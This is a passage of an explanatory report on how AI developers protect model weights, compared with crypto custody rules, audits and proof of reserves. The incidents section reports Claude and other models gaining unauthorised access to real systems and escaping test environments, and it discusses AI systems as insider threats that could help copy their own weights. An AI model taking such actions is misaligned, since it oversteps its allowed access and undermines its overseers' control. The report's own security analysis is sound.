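RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. No combination of off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the equipment needed did not exist, though RAND tried to leave out anything that required new scientific research.

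The report gave five years as an example of how long the critical measures might take to develop and deploy. RAND doubted that the work would happen unless someone actively asked for it, so this was not a forecast that developers would reach SL5 in 2029. The report recommended starting soon on physical bandwidth limits, the HSM-like devices, and isolated networks for training and research. Full SL5 would probably also require help from national security agencies, which have more experience with the attackers.

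In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, has since called for a national effort to reach that level in the United States. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes the term "SL5" from RAND.

### How reliable the scores and levels are

The feasibility scores are a rough consensus of expert opinion, not measurements. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND chose a conceptual "center of mass" rather than calculating an average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. That is a sensible way to catch errors, but a score that nobody challenged may be based on few opinions. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise.

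The scores for states are the least certain. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and this led them to recommend different defences. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Most state attacks never become public, so readers cannot check the evidence behind these views.

Opinions also differed on AI-specific attacks. Views on how feasible it is to extract weights through a model's answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Researchers had already recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but it was unclear whether anyone could recover enough to be useful.

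RAND's rule for assigning defences can also understate the risk from repeated attacks. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the matching attack. A score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%, so the rule could leave out a defence against an attack that works 15% of the time. Ten independent attempts at such an attack would have about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be lower at a company with the other defences in place, because the scores assume a victim at roughly SL1. RAND also adjusted the levels after further discussion with experts. Still, it is safer to read the levels as protection against a single operation than against years of repeated attempts.

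RAND thought its estimates were more likely to understate the threat than to overstate it. It expected that capable attackers would have methods unknown to the experts and that new tools would make existing attacks easier. Nevo later expected AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources, which would make the 2024 scores for the lower attacker classes too low.

Some of the participants also had interests in the outcome. AI companies' staff knew the most about current practice, but had reasons to prefer measures that would not slow their work. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, is chief executive of the security company Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Security companies benefit when developers worry about theft. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and they would tend to bias them in different directions.

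Even a perfect benchmark would not prove that a developer is secure. RAND's study did not include trial attacks on a system built to one of its benchmarks. A developer could adopt nearly every SL3 measure and still lose its weights through a forgotten training file on another server. Experts agreed more about which measures belonged in a benchmark than about which gave the most protection, so a company with 90% of the measures might have 90% of the protection or very little.

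The testing that SL3 requires would be the best evidence that a developer has reached that level. RAND wanted an elite outside team to do the testing, with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials to simulate an insider. RAND said the team should test each security layer separately and count a failure of either layer as a failure of the whole system.

### What the 2026 report on algorithmic insights changes

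In their July 2026 RAND report on AI developers' techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these techniques algorithmic insights. They keep the weight benchmarks but rename them weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5), and they add a parallel scale of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

A developer that wants to protect its techniques first needs a suitable weight level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. It then adds measures for people, documents and conversations. The two levels can differ, so a developer might choose WSL4 and ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more interested in its weights than in its techniques. A company that claims "SL4" should therefore say which scale it means.

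Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, and their experts rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. RAND's 2024 report had scored bribery only 1 for OC1 and OC2. The difference makes sense, because an employee can accidentally give away an idea at a conference, but not a terabyte of weights.

The techniques are worth stealing separately. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival using techniques a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power for the same result.

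The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know a whole method. ISL3 adds formal classification of data and separated networks, which an ordinary company could probably manage. ISL4 and ISL5 could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such rules to interfere with daily work more than the equivalent rules for weights, because researchers need to discuss ideas far more often than to copy a model.

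## What AI developers have disclosed since 2024

RAND's 2024 report did not rate individual companies. AI developers have since described parts of their defences in safety frameworks, risk reports and, in Anthropic's case, a share prospectus. Anthropic has published the most detail, including a list of the attackers it does not claim to stop. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves.

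### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), and models that could do more harm need a higher level. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These levels are separate from RAND's, so ASL-3 does not mean SL3.

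Anthropic first applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, so it adopted the standard as a precaution and reserved the right to drop it later. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls and described four of them in some detail.

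Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one engineer's account can't reach the weights with that account alone. The rule still depends on the second person understanding what they approve, which Bybit's three signers did not.

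Software allow-lists restrict employees' computers to approved programs. Anthropic runs them together with software that monitors for suspicious behaviour, and claimed only that the combination blocks "less sophisticated malware", which is believable. Binance's engineers installed an altered copy of a common tool and a fake job assignment, and a strict allow-list might have blocked one or both.

Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing important code. Engineers must sign each change cryptographically, some changes need extra reviewers, and a named team owns each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

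The fourth control was an egress limit on the secure systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control experimental and its own version "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that an intruder could hardly copy a model unnoticed, which means they were not that low in May 2025. The company has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot compare it with RAND's example for SL3. The early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving their systems, and why, before they could set a limit.

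Most of the remaining measures, such as dividing up networks and scanning outside code for known flaws, are standard practice at security-conscious companies. Anthropic also uses decoys that only an intruder would have reason to touch. The plans it published in October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still displays, included fake model weights among the decoys.

Two details in the 2025 report are better evidence of the maturity of Anthropic's security than its list of controls. Security and related jobs made up 5.2% of the company's staff, just inside the 5–10% it had expected to need. One of its next steps was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some people or systems were still exempt from the new controls. The company did not disclose how many exceptions there were or whether any involved model weights.

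### The attackers Anthropic left out

Anthropic named the groups that ASL-3 should stop and those it should not be expected to stop. The table's last column roughly matches these groups to RAND's classes, a comparison Anthropic did not make itself.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 | Nearest RAND class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacktivists | Yes | OC1 or OC2 |
| Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | Yes | OC3 |
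| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes | OC3 or lower |
| Employees who have no access to systems that process weights | Yes | Weaker than an OC3 insider |
| Employees who have such access, or can request it | No | OC3 insider |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 or OC5 |

The exclusion of employees is broader than Anthropic's term "sophisticated insiders" suggests, because the company defines sophistication by access rather than skill. Anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access, counts as sophisticated. That presumably includes most of the engineers who work with the weights.

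Anthropic introduced this wording on 14 May 2025 by amending a footnote, the same month it activated ASL-3. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company described the change as minor, but the change moved the people best placed to steal a model out of the standard's scope.

Two-party control still applies to these engineers, so a thief among them would need to deceive or recruit a colleague, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its controls would stop the theft. RAND's SL3 does cover such insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

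Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers from the scope of ASL-3 on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This argument is reasonable for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories may not need help from a chatbot, but it is weaker for theft in general. A state could want the weights for commercial or military use, or could lose them to someone less capable. The operations against Bybit and Binance both targeted particular engineers, and ASL-3 would not cover a similar state operation against Anthropic.

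The standard is also unclear about where cloud providers fit. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. But an executive at one of these partners who ordered staff to copy the weights could count as a corporate spy, whom ASL-3 covers, or as an insider with access, whom it doesn't.

### What has replaced the ASL-3 commitment

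ASL-3 was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Under the older versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold triggered a required standard. The new version instead introduced regular publication of a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, now has an appendix of notes on ASLs.

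Anthropic states in its roadmap that its most powerful models still have ASL-3 protections and that future protections will be at least as rigorous. But it now commits to less about how well those protections will work. The old standard required Anthropic to show that it was well protected against a list of named groups. In the roadmap, the company "hopes and expects" that the measures will keep it highly protected against most attackers, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is honest, because attackers improve and no defender can promise to keep up, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

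The main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap, "leveling up across the board", is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important improvements by 1 July 2027. The public version omits some details so as not to help attackers, but full-time employees, the board and the company's oversight trust can read the whole document. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it was building more of its own.

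A second goal, due by 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI models search them for signs of theft or sabotage. The searches would cover the behaviour of both employees and AI systems. The records would make a theft easier to detect and investigate, but would help stop it only if somebody acted on an alert before the copying finished.

The most ambitious project was a small research environment built to extreme security standards, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that in April 2026 the company expected to finish a first phase, an inventory of parts with cost and time estimates, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements first. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it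 thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October the company had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity. It had not given physical security the same attention. It planned to move some of the systems that run models into isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun to use some of the required controls in its live systems. This is early work towards RAND's SL5, which the company is not close to reaching.

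Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. This would help catch someone who secretly modified a model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying one.

The projects that Anthropic considered in February 2026 and did not choose are informative too. They included:

- a pilot in which all work with models, including internal research and training, would go through an API and not touch the raw weights;
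- a study of whether confidential computing could cover the whole life of a model;
- a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles.

The first item implies that some staff still worked directly with raw weights in early 2026. RAND allows this at SL3 in a sufficiently restricted environment, so the item doesn't show that Anthropic was below SL3. Anthropic may have since pursued any of these ideas as part of its ordinary security work.

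The Risk Reports are less useful for this purpose than their length suggests. Anthropic said in the first, from February 2026, that it would discuss security controls as well as the models. The second covers February to July 2026 and has 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary for security specialists. Its headline ratings, none above "low", are for threats such as misaligned models and help with weapons, and they do not convert to security levels on RAND's scale.

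### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other four developers published safety frameworks in 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February, revised in September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Companies revise these documents often, so the table describes their positions in 2025, which may have changed since.

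| Developer | Attacker it said it could stop | What it said about protecting weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No class of attacker on RAND's scale | Security controls before release of a model with "High" capability; a halt to development at "Critical" until suitable controls exist |
| Google DeepMind | None claimed, but RAND levels recommended for each dangerous capability | About SL2 for models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons, SL3 for ones that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for ones that can automate it |
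| Meta | No class of attacker on RAND's scale | Access for a core research team only, with protection against hacking, if a model is high-risk |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | Security standards sufficient to stop that attacker from stealing critical model information |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare because it uses RAND's scale most directly. Google recommends security levels for models with given capabilities, but the framework is not a claim that it had reached them. The company also noted that such measures are less effective if its competitors don't adopt them.

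xAI made the plainest claim of the four and offered little to support it. It promised nothing about states. Meta's position is unusual because it had published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so its security matters only for the models it holds back.

OpenAI gave somewhat more detail outside its framework. In a June 2025 post about biological risks, it said it protected weights with access control, hardened infrastructure, egress controls and monitoring. The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited which employees could know about sensitive projects, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked unapproved internet connections from its systems. These controls resemble Anthropic's, but an outsider can't tell which company applies them more strictly without knowing the size of the egress limit or the number of people with access.

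### Outside estimates and the SL5 standard

The best-known outside estimate comes from a talk on 30 May 2025, a few days after Anthropic's ASL-3 report. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put most frontier developers "somewhere around just finishing SL2" and moving firmly towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were "at a much lower security point".

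Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which studies how AI developers could reach RAND's highest security level. She meets people from these companies through her work, so she probably knew more than most outsiders. But she presented the figure as her own estimate, named no companies and described no method. She was also arguing for faster investment in security, so she had no reason to overstate how secure the companies were.

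Thiergart said in the talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, so at least one developer had probably not met all of SL2's requirements in May 2025, which suggests that the lower end of her range was accurate. Her estimate is now eighteen months old, and developers may have improved considerably since. RAND also defines its levels against attackers of fixed ability, but attackers have been improving too.

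Her estimate is consistent with what Anthropic disclosed. As Anthropic described it, ASL-3 requires protection against the outside attackers in RAND's OC3 class but not the insiders, so a company that met it would be between SL2 and SL3.

The task force has around 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI developers, data centre operators and chip suppliers, as well as national security officials. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force wants US developers to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, but is not asking them to operate at SL5 today. The institute states that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5, and thinks that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

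Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Such a model would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operation.

The first version of an SL5 standard appeared in May 2026. It deals mainly with decisions that take years to carry out, such as those about building construction, hardware and staff skills. Developers would have to start on these now to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, because they could not make the changes quickly later. Those dates are close to the five-year timeline that RAND used as an example in 2024. Some of the requirements depart significantly from standard practice, and others may need a government's help.

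The standard doesn't measure any company, but it implies that developers were not already building to these requirements in 2026 and that a data centre of ordinary design may be unable to reach SL5 without major reconstruction. This makes Anthropic's decision in October to set physical security goals for its own data centres more significant, though the public version doesn't show whether those goals match the standard.

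Thiergart also explained why developers can't simply copy the methods of intelligence agencies. Many of the developers' technical staff are not US citizens, and the American clearance process is too slow for the industry. Strict compartmentalization would slow research so much that companies would fall behind competitors. Few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She left open whether a developer could serve customers at SL5, since every outside connection is another possible route to the weights.

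### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's disbanded cost-cutting office DOGE, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's systems. The agents took less than twelve hours and exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report that draws on the Washington Post. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat system.

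Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its importance. It said the agents had reached limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but not source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company blocked the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

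The two companies also disagreed about whether the test was legitimate. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic complained that Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws in Anthropic's systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed normal research standards. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, and Cathedral, as a startup that sells security, does benefit from a dramatic result.

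The two accounts are compatible. In both, the agents entered through suppliers' software and read internal business data, and Cathedral's published claims don't contradict what Anthropic said about the weights. The separation between office systems and the weights therefore seems to have held, but it's unclear how hard the agents tried to get past it. If they never tried to move from the sales software towards the weights, the incident is no evidence that it would have stopped them.

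Transcripts and chat messages can also help a later attacker, as the June break-in at Binance did. Someone who read Anthropic's internal messages could have learned which engineers approve access to weights. Anthropic said it detected "part" of the activity, which leaves open whether it would have found the rest without Cathedral's report.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding startup Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone. The flaws were in widely used business software, so this incident is poor evidence that Anthropic is worse protected than its competitors.

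### Contractors, test environments and employees

Suppliers were also the weak point in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. A few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The contractors had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

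Anthropic's own monitoring missed the misuse for weeks. The company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

This is the closest case at an AI developer to the misuse of Binance's signing service. The contractors could use the model without holding its weights, much as the Binance thieves could get signatures without holding the signing key. The consequences differ because Anthropic could end the misuse by cancelling the access key, and it lost control only of some of the model's answers, not of the model itself.

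xAI had a similar problem in 2025. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that May that an xAI employee had accidentally published an API key online, where it remained usable for about two months and gave access to unreleased models. OpenAI's best-documented supplier case from that year was less serious. In November it disclosed that an attacker had stolen the names and email addresses of some API customers from Mixpanel, a company that analysed its web traffic. OpenAI's own systems were not part of that breach.

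*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in the summer of 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety tests. The tests should have been cut off from the internet, but an outside company had misconfigured the environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth case that summer, in which testers had deliberately given a model internet access and it took unauthorised actions. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also escaped test environments that summer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

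None of these reports involved stolen weights. They are relevant to weight security because a model that can break out of a test environment could, in principle, help copy itself, and because the Anthropic cases began with a system that was thought to be isolated but was connected. Thiergart had argued in 2025 that developers should treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. ASL-3's list of attackers did not include this threat.

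The publicly known human insider cases mostly involve documents and conversations. On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone accessing model weights, and the Chinese outlet Ifeng later reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the engineer was probably trying to record executives' conversations, which two-party control and egress limits on weights do not protect.

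Thiergart cited an older case at Google, which many people regard as a leader in security. An engineer there took more than 500 documents about chip design. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted the engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The documents did not include model weights, but the case shows that an employee at a well-defended company could copy confidential files for months.

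A developer is more likely to notice a missing document, a misused key or a hidden microphone than someone carefully copying its weights, and it may never announce a theft it has noticed. These cases therefore do not show that only weights are well protected.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic disclosed in its November 2026 IPO prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of model weights. EconoTimes reported the delay on 19 November in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the details in an essay eleven days later.

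Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei explained that the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He added that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Johnson reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

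It makes sense to improve security before pretraining, not just before release. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training in case a machine fails, so a thief can steal a valuable model months before any customer uses it. Someone who stole the weights near the end of pretraining would already have most of what the computing power had produced.

The essay also describes two other restrictions, which some news coverage confused with the delay. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and it limited employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. The filters are meant to control what customers do with a model, so they have little to do with theft of weights. Limiting internal use may reduce the risk of theft slightly, because fewer people and programs handle the model.

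The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei pointed out that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of any lead. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to other tasks, including alignment. A company is unlikely to do this only for appearances, and it would face legal trouble if its prospectus were false. The announcement is therefore better evidence than a general statement that the company takes security seriously.

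Anthropic judged that its security in the autumn of 2026 was too weak for its next model. This is consistent with its claim that its current models are adequately protected, because a more capable model attracts stronger attackers and would do more harm in their hands. Amodei's paragraph doesn't show which security level Anthropic had reached, because he did not name a RAND level, say which attackers the higher standard should stop, or list the missing controls. A company could have written the same paragraph whether it was moving from SL2 to SL3 or from SL3 to SL4.

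Six weeks is long enough to remove exceptions, reduce the number of people with access or lower an egress limit, but far too short to build an isolated data centre or replace the hardware. That rules out SL5 and probably most of SL4, unless the work was already well advanced. Anthropic aims to complete most of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027. If pretraining starts in January, the new model's weights will exist for about half a year before then.

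## Who checks: rules and audits in the two industries

Anthropic decided for itself that its security was too weak for its next model. A cryptocurrency custodian in New York has less freedom, because a state regulator can inspect it, fine it and order it to fix any problems found. AI developers now have legal duties too, though these mostly concern what they write down and publish.

### Three sets of rules in New York

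The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks, insurers and crypto firms. Part 200 of its regulations created the state's virtual-currency licence, the BitLicense. A custodian can instead get a trust company charter, which carries similar duties. Part 500 sets cybersecurity rules for every firm the department licenses. The department tightened these rules in November 2023, and the last new duties, on multifactor login and inventories of equipment, took effect on 1 November 2025 (Sidley, *New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) Clarifies Expectations*, 2025). The department's guidance letter on custody mainly concerns who owns the coins if a custodian goes bankrupt.

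The security duties below come from the licence's cybersecurity section, *Cyber security program* (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations), and from NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023).

| Duty | Part 200, the licence | Part 500, as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | A penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) every year and a search for weaknesses every quarter | A penetration test from both inside and outside the network every year, plus automated scans |
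| Access control | A written policy, with logs of administrators' actions and of physical access to hardware | Only the access each job needs, reviewed every year; multifactor login for everyone |
| Incident notice | None in the cybersecurity section | Within 72 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred; within 24 hours of paying an extortionist |
| Annual statement | A report by the security chief to the board and the department | By 15 April, a certificate of material compliance or an admission of where the firm fell short |

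The firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief both sign the annual statement, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years. This makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

Part 500 allows the tester to be "a qualified internal or external party", so a custodian may use its own staff. The largest firms, which the regulation calls Class A companies, must also have independent audits, but internal auditors can do these if managers do not influence their decisions. New York therefore doesn't require a custodian to hire an outside company to attack its systems. The department's examiners provide the outside check.

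Neither cybersecurity text requires a minimum amount of cold storage or a set number of signatures. A custodian must assess its own risks every year and choose its controls accordingly. This lets the same rules cover both an insurance broker and an exchange with billions in coins, but the regulator then relies heavily on the custodian's risk assessment.

Two clauses in Part 200 are more relevant to the thefts than the general duties are. A licence holder's security policy must address changes to "core protocols" that the holder doesn't control. Ethereum's addition of EIP-7702, which the thieves used to take over Binance's largest Ethereum wallet, was such a change. The holder must also have written procedures for securing every application it uses, which would include a supplier's website for approving transfers. A custodian that followed both clauses carefully might have found the weaknesses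 at Bybit and Binance, but a less careful one could have written a policy that mentioned protocol changes and done little else.

### What the custody guidance covers

In January 2023, two months after the exchange FTX collapsed, NYDFS published *Guidance on Custodial Structures for Customer Protection in the Event of Insolvency* (2023). The department told custodians to keep customers' coins separate from their own, both on the blockchain and in their accounts, and not to use customers' coins as security for a loan. Custodians needed the department's approval before placing coins with a sub-custodian, another firm that would hold them on the custodian's behalf, and had to disclose all these arrangements to customers.

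The department replaced the letter on 30 September 2025, with immediate effect, according to Wilson Sonsini. The new version covers the same four subjects, with more detail on sub-custodians. Arnold & Porter's *SEC and New York DFS Release New Cryptocurrency Guidance on Custody* (2025) explains that a sub-custodian should have a licence or charter from the department, or be regulated elsewhere under substantially similar rules. The service agreement should also commit the sub-custodian to New York's standards for handling the coins.

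These rules protect customers from a custodian that gambles with their money or goes bankrupt. They don't cover how a custodian generates a key, who can request a signature or what a signer must check, so a custodian could comply fully and still have all its coins stolen.

Federal regulators have addressed keys more directly. On the same day, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepted that investment funds may use state trust companies as crypto custodians under certain conditions. According to Arnold & Porter, the trust company needs written policies on matters such as private-key management, and the fund or its adviser must review recent audited accounts and reports on the company's internal controls. The fund's protection depends partly on the quality of those reports.

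### What New York's examiners found at bitFlyer

The clearest enforcement case about crypto security involves bitFlyer USA, a trading platform that also held customers' coins. In May 2023 it agreed to pay $1.2 million and to fix its failings by the end of the year. According to Alston & Bird, the department's examiners found in 2018 and 2020 that the company had not carried out the required risk assessments and had relied on a general IT audit by its Japanese parent. Many of its security policies were English translations of the parent's documents, others were still in Japanese, and some were templates that referred to "ABC Company".

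The New York Department of Financial Services found the problems at bitFlyer through routine examinations, not after a theft. Faegre Drinker's *New York Department of Financial Services Levies $1.2 Million Fine* (2023) describes the same approach in other recent cases. The main advantage of having examiners is that they can find weaknesses that would otherwise often be discovered only after a theft. But the penalty came almost five years after the first examination, and the deadline for fixing the problems was even later.

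Other cases concerned both security and anti-money-laundering controls. Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million in August 2022 and had to hire an independent consultant for 18 months (Clifford Chance's *NYDFS Flexes Enforcement Muscle In Crypto Markets* (2022)). Genesis Global Trading, which mostly did not hold customers' coins, paid $8 million in January 2024 and gave up its licence. The department alleged, among other failings, that Genesis had not properly limited employees' access and had wrongly certified its compliance for 2019 and 2020, which Genesis neither admitted nor denied (ABA Banking Journal's *Crypto firm Genesis settles with NYDFS, pays $8 Million and forfeits BitLicense* (2024)). Fortune (2024), which had seen the settlement, reported that a first examination covering the period to March 2019 had found security deficiencies, and that Genesis put "little effort or resources" into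 addressing them.

The Genesis case shows that executives can sign an annual certificate that is wrong, and that the department may not discover the error until its next examination.

The department still brings cases over risk assessments. In August 2026 it reached a settlement, including a $250,000 fine, with the money transmitter Order Express over an inadequate assessment and the weak security programme based on it (Data Protection Report, *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment*, 2026).

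### What the usual audits test

Most custodians also pay for private audits, which customers often ask to see. These audits differ greatly in what they cover.

| Audit | What it tests | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' own accounts, such as correct records of balances | Most of the ways to steal a key or misuse a signing service |
| SOC 2 | Controls for security, and optionally for availability, confidentiality and other subjects | Attacks that the chosen controls were not designed to stop |
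| ISO 27001 | Whether a firm has an organised system for finding and managing security risks | Systems outside the certificate's stated scope |
| CryptoCurrency Security Standard | How a firm creates, stores, backs up and uses keys | Weaknesses elsewhere in the company that lead to the signing system |
| Proof of reserves | Whether an exchange controls enough coins to repay customers at one moment | Who else can move the coins, and any debts the exchange has left out |

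Accountants produce SOC reports under rules from their American professional body, the AICPA. For a Type 1 report, they assess the design of a company's controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year, so it is much better evidence. In both cases the company describes its own system and chooses which controls will meet the general criteria.

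Suppose an exchange requires three executives to approve each transfer from cold storage. The auditor might pick 25 transfers and check that each has three approvals. Bybit's disastrous transfer would have passed, because three authorised people signed it. Samples also miss rare exceptions. If staff skip the rule in 1% of transfers, a random sample of 25 has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of missing them all.

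ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The firm defines which offices, products and systems the certificate covers, so a customer needs to read the scope as well as the certificate.

The CryptoCurrency Security Standard comes from the non-profit CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium and has three levels. It is the only audit in the table written specifically for keys. Its rules cover what to do when a keyholder leaves or a key leaks, and how to verify the destination and amount before using a key. The verification rule is close to what Bybit needed, but a signer who checked the destination on Safe's web page would have seen the right address. The audit's result would therefore depend on whether the auditor asked where the signer's information came from.

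### How proof of reserves works

Proof of reserves became popular after FTX turned out not to have its customers' money. It requires an exchange to show what it owes and what it holds.

To show what it owes, the exchange makes a record of each customer's balance and hashes it together with an identifier. It then joins the records in pairs. Each joint record contains the sum of the two balances and a hash of both records beneath it. If four customers have 5, 3, 2 and 10 bitcoin, the two pairs total 8 and 12, and the record at the top totals 20. The exchange publishes the top record. A customer can check that it includes their balance by asking for the neighbouring record at each step and recomputing the hashes. With 300 million customers, this takes only 29 steps.

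A dishonest exchange could invent a customer with a balance of −6 and lower the total to 14. Good schemes therefore include a cryptographic proof that no balance is negative. The exchange could also leave out a customer, and no one would notice unless that customer checked.

The exchange shows what it holds by signing a message with the keys for its addresses or moving a small amount on request. The auditor adds up the coins at those addresses and compares the total with the exchange's debts. The exchange could have borrowed the coins for the day, so frequent checks at unexpected times are better than one a year.

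Proof of reserves is useful evidence against fraud, but it reveals almost nothing about the risk of theft. A signature shows that the exchange can move the coins, but not that it alone can. The security firm Hacken checked Bybit's reserves before the $1.5 billion theft and again a few days afterwards, when Bybit had replaced the missing ether. Both results could be correct despite the theft between them.

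### South Korea's cold-storage minimum

South Korea has a more specific rule. Since July 2024, a decree has required exchanges to keep at least 80% of customers' coins, measured by economic value, in cold storage, according to the Financial Services Commission's *New Enforcement Decree on the Protection of Virtual Asset Users* (2024). The commission, the country's financial regulator, can set a different percentage for an exchange it is worried about.

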